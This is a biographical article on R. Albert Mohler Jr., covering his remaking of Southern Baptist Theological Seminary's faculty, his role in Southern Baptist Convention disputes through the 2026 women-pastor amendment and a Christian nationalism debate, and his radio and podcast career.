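# R. Albert Mohler Jr.: Southern Seminary president and host of The Briefing

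## Education, The Christian Index and the remaking of Southern Seminary

R. Albert Mohler Jr. (born 1959) is an American theologian who has been president of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky, since 1993. He also hosts The Briefing, a weekday podcast commenting on the news from a Christian point of view. The seminary, usually called Southern Seminary, trains pastors, missionaries and teachers for the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. It is the oldest of the convention's six seminaries. Mohler first became widely known for replacing most of its faculty.

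The SBC is a body of self-governing churches, without bishops, that pool their money for seminaries, missions and agencies. Each year the churches send voters, called messengers, to an annual meeting, where they elect a president. Much of the president's power lies in appointments. The president names a committee, which nominates a second committee, which nominates the trustees who govern each institution. The messengers vote on both sets of nominations. Trustees then elect a seminary's president and can dismiss its professors. A change in the convention's leadership takes about two years to produce its first new trustees and about ten to work through every board.

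Conservatives who believed that the seminaries had drifted from the Bible campaigned to win the SBC presidency ten years in a row, which would give them control of every board. Their candidate Adrian Rogers, a Memphis pastor, won in 1979, and by the end of the 1980s they controlled nearly all the major SBC bodies. Supporters call the campaign the conservative resurgence, and opponents call it the fundamentalist takeover. Its central doctrine was inerrancy, the belief that the Bible contains no errors. The moderates it displaced generally accepted modern critical study of the Bible, and many supported ordaining women.

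### A moderate student

Mohler started out among the moderates. Molly Worthen, who profiled him for Christianity Today in 2010, traced his first religious doubts to his family's move from Lakeland, Florida, to the more diverse Pompano Beach, where his classmates included Catholics and the children of rabbis. D. James Kennedy, a Presbyterian minister, gave him a book by Francis Schaeffer, an evangelical writer who defended Christianity as a complete account of reality. Mohler recalled that he did not understand all of it, but that it assured him "there were legitimate Christian answers to these questions".

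Mohler attended Florida Atlantic University in Boca Raton and then Samford University, a Baptist university in Birmingham, Alabama. According to *R. Albert Mohler*, a biography kept by Southern Seminary's archives, he entered Samford in 1977 and graduated in 1981. He earned a Master of Divinity, the standard degree for ministers, and a PhD in systematic and historical theology at Southern. He also worked there from 1983 to 1989, first as coordinator of foundation support and from 1987 as director of capital funding, while serving as assistant to Roy Honeycutt, the seminary's moderate president.

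As a student, Mohler led protests in support of women in ministry. When the SBC passed a resolution against women as pastors in 1984, he signed a full-page advertisement in the Louisville *Courier-Journal* objecting to it. He later told *Christianity Today* that he had adopted his professors' views because he had grown up trusting anything with a Southern Baptist label. He had never heard a complementarian argument, which holds that Scripture gives men and women different roles and reserves the pastorate for men.

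By his own account, a single conversation changed Mohler's mind about women's ordination. Carl F. H. Henry, one of the leading evangelical theologians of the postwar period, visited the campus toward the end of Mohler's studies, and the faculty left him in Mohler's care. Henry asked how anyone who held to inerrancy could defend women's ordination. Mohler repeated what he had learned in class and found that he could not defend it. "You will, one day, be embarrassed by this conversation," Henry told him. Within a day, Mohler said, he had concluded that the method of interpretation needed to defend women's ordination was incompatible with an inerrant Bible. Mohler is the only source for the story, which he told more than twenty years later, and it is suspiciously tidy. But it shows how he came to argue, treating a disputed question as a test of the assumptions underneath it, so that conceding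 the point means giving up the assumptions too.

His doctoral dissertation, *Evangelical theology and Karl Barth* (1989), dealt with the same problem on a larger scale. Barth (1886–1968) was the Swiss theologian who broke with liberal Protestantism without returning to inerrancy, so evangelicals found him both attractive and troubling. Mohler examined "representative models" of how evangelical theologians had responded to him. According to Worthen's account for Christianity Today, Mohler read Barth as trying to mediate between Christian and secular modern assumptions, and the study hardened his conviction that "mediating between modernity and Christian orthodoxy doesn't work". Worthen called the dissertation nuanced but thought his popular books offered little original analysis.

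Mohler was also drawn to presuppositionalism, a school of Christian apologetics whose adherents hold that no one reasons from neutral ground and that every outlook rests on founding assumptions. From this follows what he would later call the Christian worldview, a connected set of beliefs drawn from the Bible by which he judges events and ideas. It also follows that balancing a faculty between two sides with different founding assumptions does not settle their disagreement.

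### The Christian Index and the election of 1993

In 1989 Mohler became editor of *The Christian Index*, the newspaper of Georgia's Baptists. He covered the SBC conflict at its height and told *Christianity Today* that the two parties held "two fundamentally different understandings of the Baptist faith". He argued that politics and personalities did not explain the conflict. His editorials made his allegiance plain enough that in 1993 Jack Harwell, editor of the moderate monthly *Baptists Today*, described him as an "unquestioned fundamentalist".

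Baptist News Global's *Mohler presidency marked by change* (2009) dates his change of sides to these four years in Georgia, whereas the Henry story puts it earlier, in Louisville. Both can be right, since he seems to have changed his mind about women's ordination as a student and publicly joined the conservatives later, as an editor. That gap explains his mixed reception among the Southern faculty. Some remembered him as Honeycutt's assistant and were cautiously hopeful, while those who had been reading the *Index* did not share that hope.

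By then the board had been pressing the faculty for some time. Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists* reported that about twelve years into the SBC conflict, the trustees voted 36 to 14 to add criteria for hiring, promotion and tenure. Before the vote, professors had to sign only the Abstract of Principles, the seminary's founding statement of doctrine. The trustees added affirmations from a 1987 report on the denominational dispute, so the board had adopted tests beyond the Abstract before Mohler had the power to impose them.

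Honeycutt announced his retirement in the fall of 1992. Many people considered Mohler, who was 33 and had never led a school, a long shot to succeed him. Mohler told The Pathway, the Missouri Baptist newspaper, that the trustees elected him because people already knew him and how he would act as president. Conservatives had a majority on the board, though many of their opponents were still members. Mohler believed that Southern Baptists had given the six seminaries a mandate to reflect the convention's conservative theology.

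The trustees elected Mohler on 26 March 1993. Some accounts place the appointment in February, but the seminary's archives and the recording of *News Conference for the Newly Elected President* (1993), at which Honeycutt appeared beside him, give the March date. He took office on 1 August, as Christianity Today's *News from the North American Scene* (1993) had said in June he would. Percy's *President Mohler Becomes the Longest Tenured President in Southern Seminary History* (2023) gives both dates. The inauguration followed on 14 and 15 October, with Henry and the evangelist Billy Graham as guests of honor.

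### The Abstract of Principles

Mohler set out his program on 31 August 1993, at the ceremony where he signed the Abstract himself. His speech, *A Convocation Address* (1993), is the fullest early statement of his case, and most of it is history. James P. Boyce, the seminary's principal founder, wanted a school whose teachers would all be bound by a written confession. Basil Manly Jr. did the most to bring the Abstract to its final form, working from the Second London Confession, a Baptist revision of the Presbyterians' Westminster Confession. The Abstract was Calvinist, teaching that God chooses some people for eternal life out of mercy, not because of any merit foreseen in them. Under the seminary's Fundamental Laws of 1858, every professor had to subscribe to the Abstract, and the board had an "imperative duty" to remove any professor it judged to have violated the pledge.

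Mohler used this to argue that those who train ministers should meet a stricter standard than students or churches do, and should sign it without private reservations. Boyce had held that heresy usually begins with one gifted person, who does the most damage as a professor of theology. He thought signing was no hardship, since anyone who could not sign was free to work elsewhere. Students would not face a doctrinal test. Mohler added that professors should expose students to the full range of modern thought but judge it by the Abstract.

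Mohler also quoted Boyce's account of a rule the drafters had followed, that the seminary should take no position on any point that divided the denomination. Boyce meant the signature to protect the professors as well as the churches. In another passage Mohler quoted, Boyce said that professors with a confession to point to could refute any charge of heresy, and nobody could whisper about their peculiar opinions.

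### Marshall and Garland

The first test came within a year and concerned Molly Marshall, who had taught at the seminary since 1984 and in 1988 had become the first woman to receive tenure in its school of theology. According to Christianity Today's news round-up *Finance Agency Faces $500,000 Suit* (1994), Mohler told her on 19 August 1994 that he would begin dismissal proceedings unless she resigned. She resigned that day, effective 31 December. Her accusers said she taught feminist theology and universalism, the belief that God will eventually save everyone. She denied both charges.

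Universalism would have been a clear breach of the Abstract, whose last article consigns the wicked to everlasting punishment. But because Marshall resigned, nobody had to prove the accusation before the board. Mohler did not make the case in public either, and he declined to explain how she had broken the Abstract when Prather (1994) covered the story for the *Lexington Herald-Leader* two weeks later in *Female minister says gender played role in job disputes*. Marshall said her sex had played a part in the dispute.

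The larger fight began over a job applicant. The Carver School of Church Social Work, then ten years old, ran the only accredited master's program in social work at any American seminary, and it was short-staffed. Texas Baptists Committed, a moderate group, reported that a contract professor, Timothy Johnson, had resigned citing racism and a broken promise of a tenure-track post. The school's dean, Diana Garland, led the search for a replacement and found David Sherwood, who headed the social work program at Gordon College, an evangelical school in Massachusetts. Faculty and student committees liked him, and his interview with Mohler reportedly went well. Mohler then asked him to answer further questions in writing. Sherwood would not rule out women as pastors, and Mohler refused to hire him.

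Christianity Today's *Dean's Dismissal Draws Faculty, Student Protests* (1995) is the best contemporary account of what followed. In March 1995 Garland publicly criticized the decision, and Mohler removed her as dean, though she remained a tenured professor. In a letter to students dated 20 March, she warned that the Carver School could lose its accreditation if it fell below six faculty members. Mohler had offered to let the trustees review the case, but she said they would not have decided before October, too late to fill the post. Mohler said there had been time, and that she had chosen to go public instead of taking the orderly route open to her.

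The quarrel made Mohler's hiring criteria public. He required new professors to affirm that salvation comes only through the Christian gospel, and to oppose homosexuality, abortion and women in the pastorate, none of which the Abstract explicitly opposed. Students joined the protests, and 37 of the 65 faculty members signed a resolution backing Garland's stand. A seven-member faculty committee complained that Mohler had not told them about his additional criteria when he arrived, and said the seminary was in "a virtual state of crisis". Mohler denied that he had failed to communicate, saying, "They do not like what has been communicated."

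On 18 April 1995 the trustees endorsed Garland's removal and how Mohler had carried it out. They backed his request to consider only conservative candidates, and they barred professors from using class time to undermine the seminary's policies. They also offered the faculty early retirement and cut spending by $900,000, because enrollment and gifts were falling. The Carver School took no new students that autumn. Mohler said then that he did not foresee closing it, but in 1997 the trustees abolished it on his recommendation. He argued that social work had become too secular and liberal to fit the seminary's mission. Garland moved to Baylor University in Texas, where she became dean of another school of social work.

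### Who left, and who came

Baptist News Global reported that about 60 percent of the faculty left in the four years after Marshall's departure. Worthen wrote in Christianity Today that the faculty and administration turned over almost completely within three years of Mohler's inauguration. Her account includes administrators, while Baptist News Global counted only professors, which may explain some of the difference. Some professors resigned under pressure and others accepted generous retirement terms. Their replacements shared Mohler's views on inerrancy, abortion, homosexuality and women's ordination, and mostly his Calvinism.

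The curriculum also changed. Boyce, the seminary's associate's degree program for adults, became a four-year undergraduate college in the late 1990s. In 2005 the seminary adopted counseling based on the Bible alone. This replaced the tradition of pastoral counseling associated with Wayne Oates, who had combined psychology with biblical training over 45 years of teaching there.

Enrollment had peaked in 1986, under Honeycutt, and was in decline when the trustees met in 1995. It later passed that peak. More than 5,000 students enrolled in 2017 and 4,448 in 2021–22, and Southern Seminary now reports roughly 4,000. Boyce College, which draws over a thousand students a year, accounts for part of the growth, so these totals can't be compared directly with the seminary's earlier enrollment. The academic staff now numbers 72, close to the 65 of 1995. The purge clearly did not empty the school, but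 the moderates had worried mainly that Southern would become an intellectual backwater, and enrollment doesn't measure the quality of its scholarship.

### Restoration or purge

Supporters describe these years as a recovery. *Renewal*, Southern Seminary's own account of the period, describes Mohler's task as remaking the faculty until the whole school upheld inerrancy and Baptist orthodoxy. The Gospel Coalition's *20 years ago today mohler elected as president of southern seminary* (2013), also sympathetic to Mohler, cites the historian George Marsden's judgment that no denomination had seen such a shift before. Mohler defended the speed of the change to Ligonier Ministries (2011), arguing that institutions move left through small compromises but cannot be corrected gradually, because a school cannot announce that it is tolerating "less and less heresy". He said the intense controversy lasted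 five or six years.

Carey Newman, who joined the faculty in 1993 and left after five years, told Christianity Today that Mohler had recruited students as "spies in the classes" who reported what their professors said. E. Glenn Hinson, one of the older professors, conceded that he and his colleagues were somewhat removed from the average churchgoer, but maintained that they had taught people to love the Bible without hiding its difficulties. Garland objected in 1995 that the seminary no longer allowed for differences even on personal views unrelated to its confession.

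Her point exposes a weakness in the supporters' claim that Mohler returned the school to a confession its professors had already signed. That claim fits the charge against Marshall, if the charge was true, but not Sherwood's case, because the Abstract contained nothing about women as pastors. Southern Baptists were divided on the subject, as Mohler knew, having been on the other side ten years earlier. By Boyce's own rule, the seminary should have stayed out of the dispute. The convention did not add the restriction on women as pastors to its statement of faith, the Baptist Faith and Message, until 2000.

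One reply is that Sherwood was an applicant, and a president who is not allowed to dismiss a professor for a view outside the confession may still prefer to hire someone else. Mohler also said in 1995 that he did not question the evangelical credentials of people who disagreed with him about women pastors. But the reply covers only hiring, and doesn't help a sitting professor who had signed the confession in good faith and now found the president and trustees asking for more.

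Few of the moderates denied that Baptists could have confessions. Bill Leonard, a historian who had taught at the old Southern, joked that Baptists are non-creedal "except when they decide to be". The two sides disagreed about who decides what fidelity requires. Mohler and the trustees thought that a seminary belongs to the churches that pay for it, and that its professors should hold what most of those churches believe now. Garland and the 37 who backed her stand thought the school could demand no more than the written confession required. Professors still sign the Abstract in public, and according to Southern Seminary's *The Battle of Ideas Is a War for Our Souls*, they must do so without hesitation, mental reservation or any private arrangement with the administration.

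### The 2018 report on slavery and racism

In 1993 Mohler had based his case on the authority of the founders. In 2017 he asked six current and former professors to examine the founders' record on race. Southern Seminary released their report on 12 December 2018, after a year of research. All four founding professors, Boyce, Manly, John Broadus and William Williams, had owned slaves. By some counts, they owned more than fifty people between them. They had defended slavery as righteous and assumed that Black people were inferior. Later professors supported the return of white rule in the South during Reconstruction, endorsed the "Lost Cause" defense of the Confederacy, and argued for segregation.

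President Duke McCall integrated the campus in 1951 in defiance of Kentucky law. Martin Luther King Jr. spoke in the chapel ten years later, after which many donors withheld their gifts. But the committee's findings concerned the people who had built the institution, and Mohler did not try to soften them. He called the report an "honest lament" and admitted that it came late. He said the seminary could not separate its history from that of the SBC, which Baptists in the South had formed in 1845 after a national Baptist body refused to appoint a slaveholder as a missionary.

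An interracial coalition of ministers then asked the seminary to follow the report by giving money to nearby Black colleges. Mohler and the board's chairman, F. Matthew Schmucker, refused, citing SBC policy and writing that "we do not believe that financial reparations are the appropriate response". The seminary had already conceded the facts, and Mohler had described its responsibility as knowing and telling the truth about the institution. The ministers thought it also owed something to the Black colleges.

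## Mohler in Southern Baptist and national disputes

A seminary president has no authority over Southern Baptist churches and only one vote at the annual meeting. Mohler's influence on the wider convention owes much to his long tenure. The convention's constitution limits SBC presidents to two consecutive one-year terms, while Mohler has run Southern Seminary since 1993. Its graduates become pastors, messengers and trustees. He also argues his positions every weekday on The Briefing, and he contributed to two of the most important texts put to the messengers, the 2000 statement of faith and the 2026 constitutional amendment.

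### The Baptist Faith and Message of 2000

In 1999 Paige Patterson, then SBC president, appointed a committee under Adrian Rogers to revise the convention's 1963 statement of faith. Its members included Mohler and Richard Land, head of the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the SBC's public policy agency. *Southern Baptists vote to advance a formal ban on churches with women pastors* (Smith, 2026) credits Mohler with a lead role in the drafting. The messengers adopted the new Baptist Faith and Message in June 2000.

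Moderates objected most to the committee's removal of a sentence in the 1963 text that made Jesus Christ the criterion for interpreting the Bible. Conservatives believed that liberal readers had used the sentence to set aside passages they disliked, while moderates thought the committee was putting the Bible above Christ. The revision also added that "the office of pastor is limited to men as qualified by Scripture", the rule that had kept David Sherwood from a job at Southern five years earlier.

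The SBC cannot impose a creed on self-governing churches, but it can require its employees to affirm one and decide which churches belong. Its constitution now admits only churches whose faith and practice "closely identifies" with its statement of faith. Mohler defends this arrangement in Baptist Press' *Mohler discusses SBC future, cooperation in BP interview*, where he calls the SBC "a confessional denomination." He worries that younger pastors, who did not live through the conservative resurgence, don't know why its doctrines had to be spelled out.

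The rule on pastors was open to interpretation because many churches give the title to several people on staff. *Mohler adamant proposed amendment not to address anything beyond pastoral office, preaching* (Rash, 2026) reports that Mohler said publicly in 2000 that the restriction applied only to the senior pastor. He took a broader view of the restriction in 2026.

### The 2021 presidential race

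Mohler became a candidate for SBC president in 2019, but the SBC canceled its 2020 meeting because of the pandemic, so the vote took place in Nashville in June 2021. He was the best known of the four candidates and came third.

| Candidate | First ballot | Runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Stone, Georgia pastor | 5,216 (36.5%) | 6,278 (47.8%) |
| Ed Litton, Alabama pastor | 4,630 (32.4%) | 6,834 (52.0%) |
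| Albert Mohler | 3,764 (26.3%) | – |
| Randy Adams, Northwest Baptist executive | 673 (4.7%) | – |

The most likely explanation is that he lost support on both sides. The Conservative Baptist Network backed Stone. The group formed in 2020 and accused SBC leaders, including those at the seminaries, of tolerating critical race theory, an academic approach that treats racism as built into laws and institutions. In November 2020 Mohler and the other five seminary presidents declared the theory incompatible with the Baptist Faith and Message. Their statement did not satisfy the Network, and it angered Black pastors, some of whom took their churches out of the SBC. Many messengers who cared most about racial reconciliation preferred Litton, who was nominated by Fred Luter, the convention's first Black president.

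Mohler had also hurt himself with these voters by saying in a 1998 television interview, which resurfaced in 2020, that enslaved people should have obeyed their masters. He told Religion News Service that it was "an incredibly stupid comment" and repudiated it. In the runoff Litton gained about 2,200 votes and Stone about 1,060, so Mohler's supporters seem to have been closer to Litton than to Stone's side, which was to Mohler's right.

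### Sexual abuse

In May 2018 the trustees of Southwestern Seminary in Texas removed Patterson, one of the two architects of the conservative resurgence, as president. A recording had resurfaced in which he described counseling a woman to stay with an abusive husband. Mohler responded with an essay that Christianity Today also published, under the title *The Humiliation of the Southern Baptist Convention*. He wrote that the SBC was in the midst of its own "horrifying #MeToo moment" and admitted, "I did not see this coming. I was wrong." He had thought of sexual abuse as a Roman Catholic problem, tied to celibacy and a secretive hierarchy.

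In the essay, Mohler went further than most conservative leaders did at the time. He conceded that opponents of the resurgence, who had called it a grab for power, now appeared to have had a point, but insisted that they had misjudged its motives. He denied that complementarian teaching leads to abuse and wrote that accusations of this kind need independent outside investigation.

Mohler's failure to make that last demand of a friend, C. J. Mahaney, caused him trouble. Mahaney had led Sovereign Grace Ministries, a network of churches, and plaintiffs in a 2012 lawsuit accused him and other leaders of helping to conceal child sexual abuse. Mahaney denied it, and a court dismissed most of the case because the claims came too late. In 2013 Mohler signed a statement supporting him. In February 2019, days after the *Houston Chronicle* and *San Antonio Express-News* published an investigation of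 some 380 Southern Baptist leaders and volunteers accused of sexual misconduct, Mohler told the *Chronicle* that he had been wrong to sign. He said he had acted without due regard for what the victims were saying and without adequate knowledge, and that he was responsible for this.

Advocates for survivors welcomed such a plain admission from someone of his standing, but it came late. He apologized six years after the statement, nine months after his own essay had called for outside investigations, and only when the newspapers had made the subject unavoidable. The important facts about the lawsuit were already known before 2019. The apology reads as sincere, but it doesn't explain why he waited nine months after the essay to make it.

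Survivors complained again in 2023, when they learned that Southern Seminary had joined the SBC in a brief to the Kentucky Supreme Court. The brief argued that a longer time limit for abuse lawsuits should not apply retroactively to institutions. The convention's mood has since moved far from Mohler's language of 2018. *SBC tries to move on from abuse crisis*, a report on the June 2026 meeting, found that both candidates for SBC president denied there was an abuse crisis, and one called it a "snipe hunt".

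### Trump and the ERLC

Mohler opposed Donald Trump in 2016 because of Trump's character, and voted for neither major candidate. In the 1990s he had argued that Bill Clinton's conduct made him unfit for office, and he told CNN that if he supported Trump he would have to "apologize to former President Bill Clinton". He asked whether evangelicals should destroy their moral credibility for a man "beneath the baseline level of human decency".

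In April 2020 he announced that he would vote for Trump and expected to vote Republican in presidential elections from then on. He said that Trump had appointed the judges and pursued the abortion policies that Mohler had doubted he would deliver, and that the parties had moved so far apart on abortion, sexuality and religious liberty that a vote was now mainly a choice between platforms. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 he condemned the riot and Trump's part in it, but he stood by his vote. In 2022 he told a conservative Christian conference that believers who "vote wrongly" are "unfaithful", because a vote is a trust from God. He supported Trump again in 2024 but criticized his softer position on abortion.

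His first reason is a fair response to evidence, since he had predicted that Trump would be unreliable and Trump appointed the judges. But in 2016 he had asked how supporting such a man would affect evangelicals' credibility, whatever Trump did in office, and this reason does not answer that question. In arguing from party platforms, Mohler avoids the question by giving character less weight, which he had not allowed Clinton's defenders to do.

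The change also distanced him from the ERLC. Russell Moore, who led the agency from 2013 to 2021, had been a dean under Mohler at Southern and remained one of Trump's most prominent evangelical critics. Many Southern Baptists never forgave the agency for his criticism, and they later also faulted it over immigration and abortion legislation. In 2025 Mohler, once a firm supporter, spoke of "grave doubts" about its usefulness. He thought it risky to assign one office to speak for the convention on contested questions when pastors and the heads of other SBC bodies could do so. That June the messengers voted 3,744 to 2,819 to keep the agency, with 43 percent voting to begin abolishing it. Its president, Brent Leatherwood, resigned the next month.

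### The "truth and unity" amendment

Until 2021 the SBC had taken no national action against churches with women pastors. According to Religion News Service's *Southern Baptists pass a ban on women pastors again* (2026), two social media posts led it to act. The Bible teacher Beth Moore wrote in 2019 about speaking at a church on Mother's Day, and in 2021 Saddleback Church, a California megachurch, announced that it had ordained women on its staff. The SBC expelled Saddleback in 2023. Over seven years its credentials committee, which reviews churches' standing, found 44 churches with women pastors on staff. Of these, twenty left voluntarily and the SBC expelled ten.

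Some Southern Baptists wanted a rule in the constitution as well. Amending it requires a two-thirds vote at two consecutive annual meetings. The first version, as read out by a moderator at the panel discussion *The State of the SBC*, would have admitted only churches with men as "any kind of pastor or elder". It passed in 2023 but fell short of two-thirds in 2024. A similar proposal failed in 2025.

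Mohler announced his own version on 18 May 2026. Under it, the SBC would no longer count a church as cooperating if the church appointed, affirmed or endorsed a woman in the "office or function" of pastor, elder or overseer. He at first added "such as preaching to the assembled congregation". Critics pointed out that "such as" made preaching only one example, so a future convention could add others. The worry grew when Mohler answered a question about whether a woman who discussed a sermon on a podcast was acting as a pastor. Biblical Recorder's *Mohler narrows amendment to preaching, resolution addresses women’s roles* (2026) reported that he replaced "such as" with "specifically" on 2 June.

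He gave his reasons in Kentucky Today's *Q&A* (2026). He said the amendment included the word "function" because a church in Texas had kept women in the same work but called them shepherds instead of pastors. He also said the amendment would save time, since the convention had not needed to debate homosexuality on the floor after putting a rule about it into its constitution a generation earlier. His main argument was that the mainline Protestant denominations that ordained women had learned to read the Bible in a way that later let them accept same-sex relationships. "By no coincidence," he said, the same churches had generally done both. Carl Henry had used a similar argument to change Mohler's mind when Mohler was a student.

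The efficiency argument is weaker than it sounds. Mohler agreed that the SBC could already exclude a church over women pastors, and Rash notes that an excluded church could still appeal to the next annual meeting. The amendment would settle which rule applied, but it wouldn't stop such cases from reaching the meeting. Mohler's argument about interpretation describes a real pattern among mainline churches but fits less well elsewhere. Smith points out that many Pentecostal churches have prominent women pastors and remain conservative.

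Most objectors inside the SBC did not defend women pastors. Ron Madison, a retired pastor quoted in The Alabama Baptist's *First person* (2026), said the women who wanted pastoral authority had left the SBC long ago and asked, "Where is the problem?" He thought the convention should worry about its failures in evangelism. Rash (2026), in *Pondering how to understand the coming 'truth and unity' SBC amendment*, asked whether the wording would let national leaders intrude on self-governing churches, and whether "preaching" covered a testimony or a large Bible study. She added that the constitution already mentions annual reports as a sign of cooperation, but the SBC has not enforced this, and some churches choose when and how much to report. Baptist Standard's *Voices* (2026) objected that the amendment would list a church where a woman preaches alongside one that ignores sexual abuse.

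In Orlando, Mohler needed the messengers to suspend a standing rule that would have sent his motion to the SBC's Executive Committee and delayed a vote by a year. They suspended it on 9 June and took up the amendment the next morning. Doug Mize, a pastor from South Carolina, was the only opponent who got to speak. He said no SBC church had a woman as lead pastor and told the messengers, "What we have already works." Colin Smothers, a Kansas pastor, then spoke in favor and moved to end the debate. Barkley (2026), in *Truth and Unity Amendment Receives Initial Two-thirds Approval*, timed the discussion at 8 minutes and 22 seconds of the 20 minutes allotted and reported that other speakers were still waiting at the microphones.

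Smothers also teaches at Southern Seminary. Wingfield (2026), in *Bulletin*, likened the episode to the floor tactics of the conservative resurgence. The rules allowed messengers to end debate this way, but more than two-thirds had to agree. Ending debate also prevented anyone from proposing changes to the wording, and Mohler had asked messengers not to propose any.

The amendment passed by 6,028 votes to 2,026, or 74.66 percent of the 8,074 ballots. It takes effect only if two-thirds of those voting approve it again at the 2027 meeting in Indianapolis. The 2023 amendment also passed its first vote but failed at the second.

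Reporters asked Mohler that afternoon how broadly the text applied, and he replied that "'specifically' means 'specifically'". Biblical Recorder's *In press conference, Mohler gets specific on his amendment’s purpose* (2026) reports that he said the amendment did not concern women who teach Sunday school or serve as missionaries. He said he would love to hear his wife give her testimony in church on a Sunday morning, because "that's not preaching." He did not think the SBC had the will to pry into individual churches.

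These assurances concern the function of a pastor. He had told the messengers that the amendment was "comprehensive" on the office. He advised churches not to use the title for a woman who works with children or youth, and he told Kentucky Today that somebody could already challenge such a church under the existing statement of faith. His position on this has changed, since in 2000 he said that the limit applied to senior pastors. He explains the difference by saying that social media had brought to light churches he hadn't known about and that the drafters never discussed women who preach without the title. That explains the clause on preaching but not the inclusion of assistant pastors, whose titles were common enough in 2000 for him to have addressed them then. He says the amendment contains no new doctrine. His belief that only men should be pastors isn't new, but he now applies it to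 more people. His reading of the amendment also can't bind later conventions. Baptist Standard's *Mohler amendment to SBC Constitution passes* (2026) reported that the SBC president, Clint Pressley, answered "The amendment says what it says" when a messenger asked about its implications for women in ministry.

### Acknowledgment and blasphemy

Later that summer Mohler had a dispute with one of his oldest allies over how far a government should recognize Christianity. He had already written about the subject in *What Is Missing from Our Constitutional Order?*, a Christ Over All essay on the theme of a speech he gave in 2024. He argued that "the framers of the Constitution made a mistake" by assuming that American law rested on belief in God and Christian morality without writing this down, which allowed later generations to treat the Constitution as secular. He cited William Williams of Connecticut,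 a signer of the Declaration of Independence who wanted the Constitution to affirm one living God.

Mohler's remedy was a "doctrine of acknowledgment", by which the state would recognize God as the source of human dignity and rights. He said this was compatible with Baptist belief because the government would not establish a church or perform religious rites. Unbelievers would remain unbelievers but would be held to a basic morality derived from Christianity. In practice, he wanted the federal government to define marriage as the union of a man and a woman and to define human life in line with biblical theism.

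He went further in a chapter of *Five Views on Christian Nationalism* (2026). Christian nationalism is a disputed label for the view that a nation's laws or constitution should formally acknowledge Christianity. Canon Press, which published the book, was founded by Douglas Wilson, an Idaho pastor who accepts the label. The contributors had to imagine that the United States had collapsed and propose a constitution for one of its successor states, where about three-quarters of the people were evangelical Protestants. *Al Mohler vs. The First Amendment* (Throckmorton, 2026), a hostile account by a psychologist who writes against Christian nationalism, quotes Mohler's chapter at length. Mohler wrote that acknowledging theism "will not be enough" and that the state must also acknowledge the lordship of Christ and the authority of Scripture.

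Mohler wrote that "the government has full right to restrict and punish" blasphemy, which he defined politically, as an attempt to undermine the legitimacy of the state's acknowledgment of Christianity. Throckmorton observed that under this definition a citizen could mock God, but a historian who denied the nation's Christian foundation might be breaking the law. Throckmorton was quite sarcastic and treated a proposal for an imaginary country as a plan for the present one, but Mohler's definition does seem to cover the historian.

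Mohler also took part in a debate with other contributors at New Saint Andrews College in Idaho. *Richard Land says Mohler's views defy Baptist principles* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that Mohler said there that officeholders should make a "public and authentic acknowledgment" of the nation's commitment to the God of the Bible, "specifically the Holy Trinity", and should also acknowledge the "binding moral authority of the Bible".

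Land, who had taken part in the conservative resurgence and served with Mohler on the committee of 2000, answered in the *Christian Post* in early September. *Baptists React to Al Mohler's Abandonment of Baptist Principles* (Throckmorton, 2026) quotes his opening, which described the "surprise, and even bewilderment" of Baptist colleagues who had contacted him. Land cited the article on religious liberty in the Baptist Faith and Message, which forbids the state to impose penalties for religious opinions of any kind. He argued that Mohler was proposing a religious test for office, which the Constitution prohibits, and that it would have kept Thomas Jefferson, whom he called a Unitarian, out of the presidency. He also warned that aggressive secularists today would be more likely to use blasphemy laws against evangelicals than evangelicals would be to use them against secularists.

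Mohler replied on 14 September in WORLD Opinions, the commentary site he edits. *Mohler answers Land’s critique on Christian nationalism* (Wingfield, 2026) quotes his comment on the format, "I am not built to address hypotheticals like this." *Albert Mohler Backs Down on Blasphemy Laws* (Throckmorton, 2026) quotes his admission that he "blew it" on blasphemy. Mohler wrote that he should have left doctrinal judgments to the church and "left the government out of it". He accepted the sentence Land had cited from the confession and said, "I am gladly regulated by the confession of faith". He added that he had never supported conventional blasphemy laws, and he had in fact written against them in 2011.

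He kept the principle, writing, "I stand by my argument on acknowledgement," but he conceded that it was not politically possible at present and called it a tool for thinking. The awkward hypothetical cannot explain this part of his view, because the earlier essay was about the actual Constitution.

His position on officeholders is less clear. He did not withdraw the requirement, but he said that acknowledgment would not have barred Jefferson, since it is "not a test of personal religious beliefs". That fits the first half of what he had said in Idaho, because a Unitarian could truthfully say that the nation had committed itself to the Trinity without believing in it himself. But the second half was that the Bible has binding moral authority, and anyone who sincerely acknowledges that has stated a religious belief. Jefferson, who cut the miracles out of his copy of the Gospels, could hardly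 have done so.

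## The Briefing, earlier radio work and the books

Mohler answered Land on a site he edits. He has had his own regular outlet for most of the time since 2001, first on local radio, then on a national network and, since 2010, in podcasts.

### From radio to podcast

His first show, Truth on the Line, first aired in Louisville on 6 June 2001 and ran for half an hour each Wednesday. According to Baptist Press, early guests included James Merritt, then SBC president, and Phillip E. Johnson, a Berkeley law professor and leading critic of Darwinism. Mohler said on the first program that he wanted to "help arm this generation of Christians" to think in distinctively Christian ways, because otherwise "we're going to be out-thought by the world." He said the Bible would be the authority on both old questions and new ones that the SBC's founders could not have imagined. He gave homosexuality as his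 example, since no American denomination had felt the need to take a position on it in 1845.

The Albert Mohler Program, a live one-hour call-in show, followed in 2004. It aired every weekday on the Salem Radio Network, a Christian broadcaster, and on Wednesdays listeners could ask Mohler anything. By 2010 more than 100 stations carried it. Baptist Press reported that the next step would probably have been a three-hour daily show, which Mohler called impractical for someone with a seminary to run. On the second-to-last day, Russell Moore, then still a friend and colleague, took over as host so that callers could roast Mohler, according to TuneIn's archive *Best of Albert Mohler*. The last live broadcast was on 2 July 2010.

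Mohler returned on 7 September with two podcasts, The Briefing and Thinking in Public. Southern Seminary's *Mohler announces podcast, SBTS launches iPad giveaway* (2010) described The Briefing as "daily worldview analysis about the leading news headlines and cultural conversations". Podcasting freed him from a fixed broadcast time and let him choose subjects without waiting for callers, and his audience no longer had to be near a radio. The Briefing ran for about 18 minutes in 2014, when Southern Seminary's *Mohler begins new Q&A podcast* (2014) announced a Saturday edition for listeners' questions, and now usually runs for 25 to 29 minutes.

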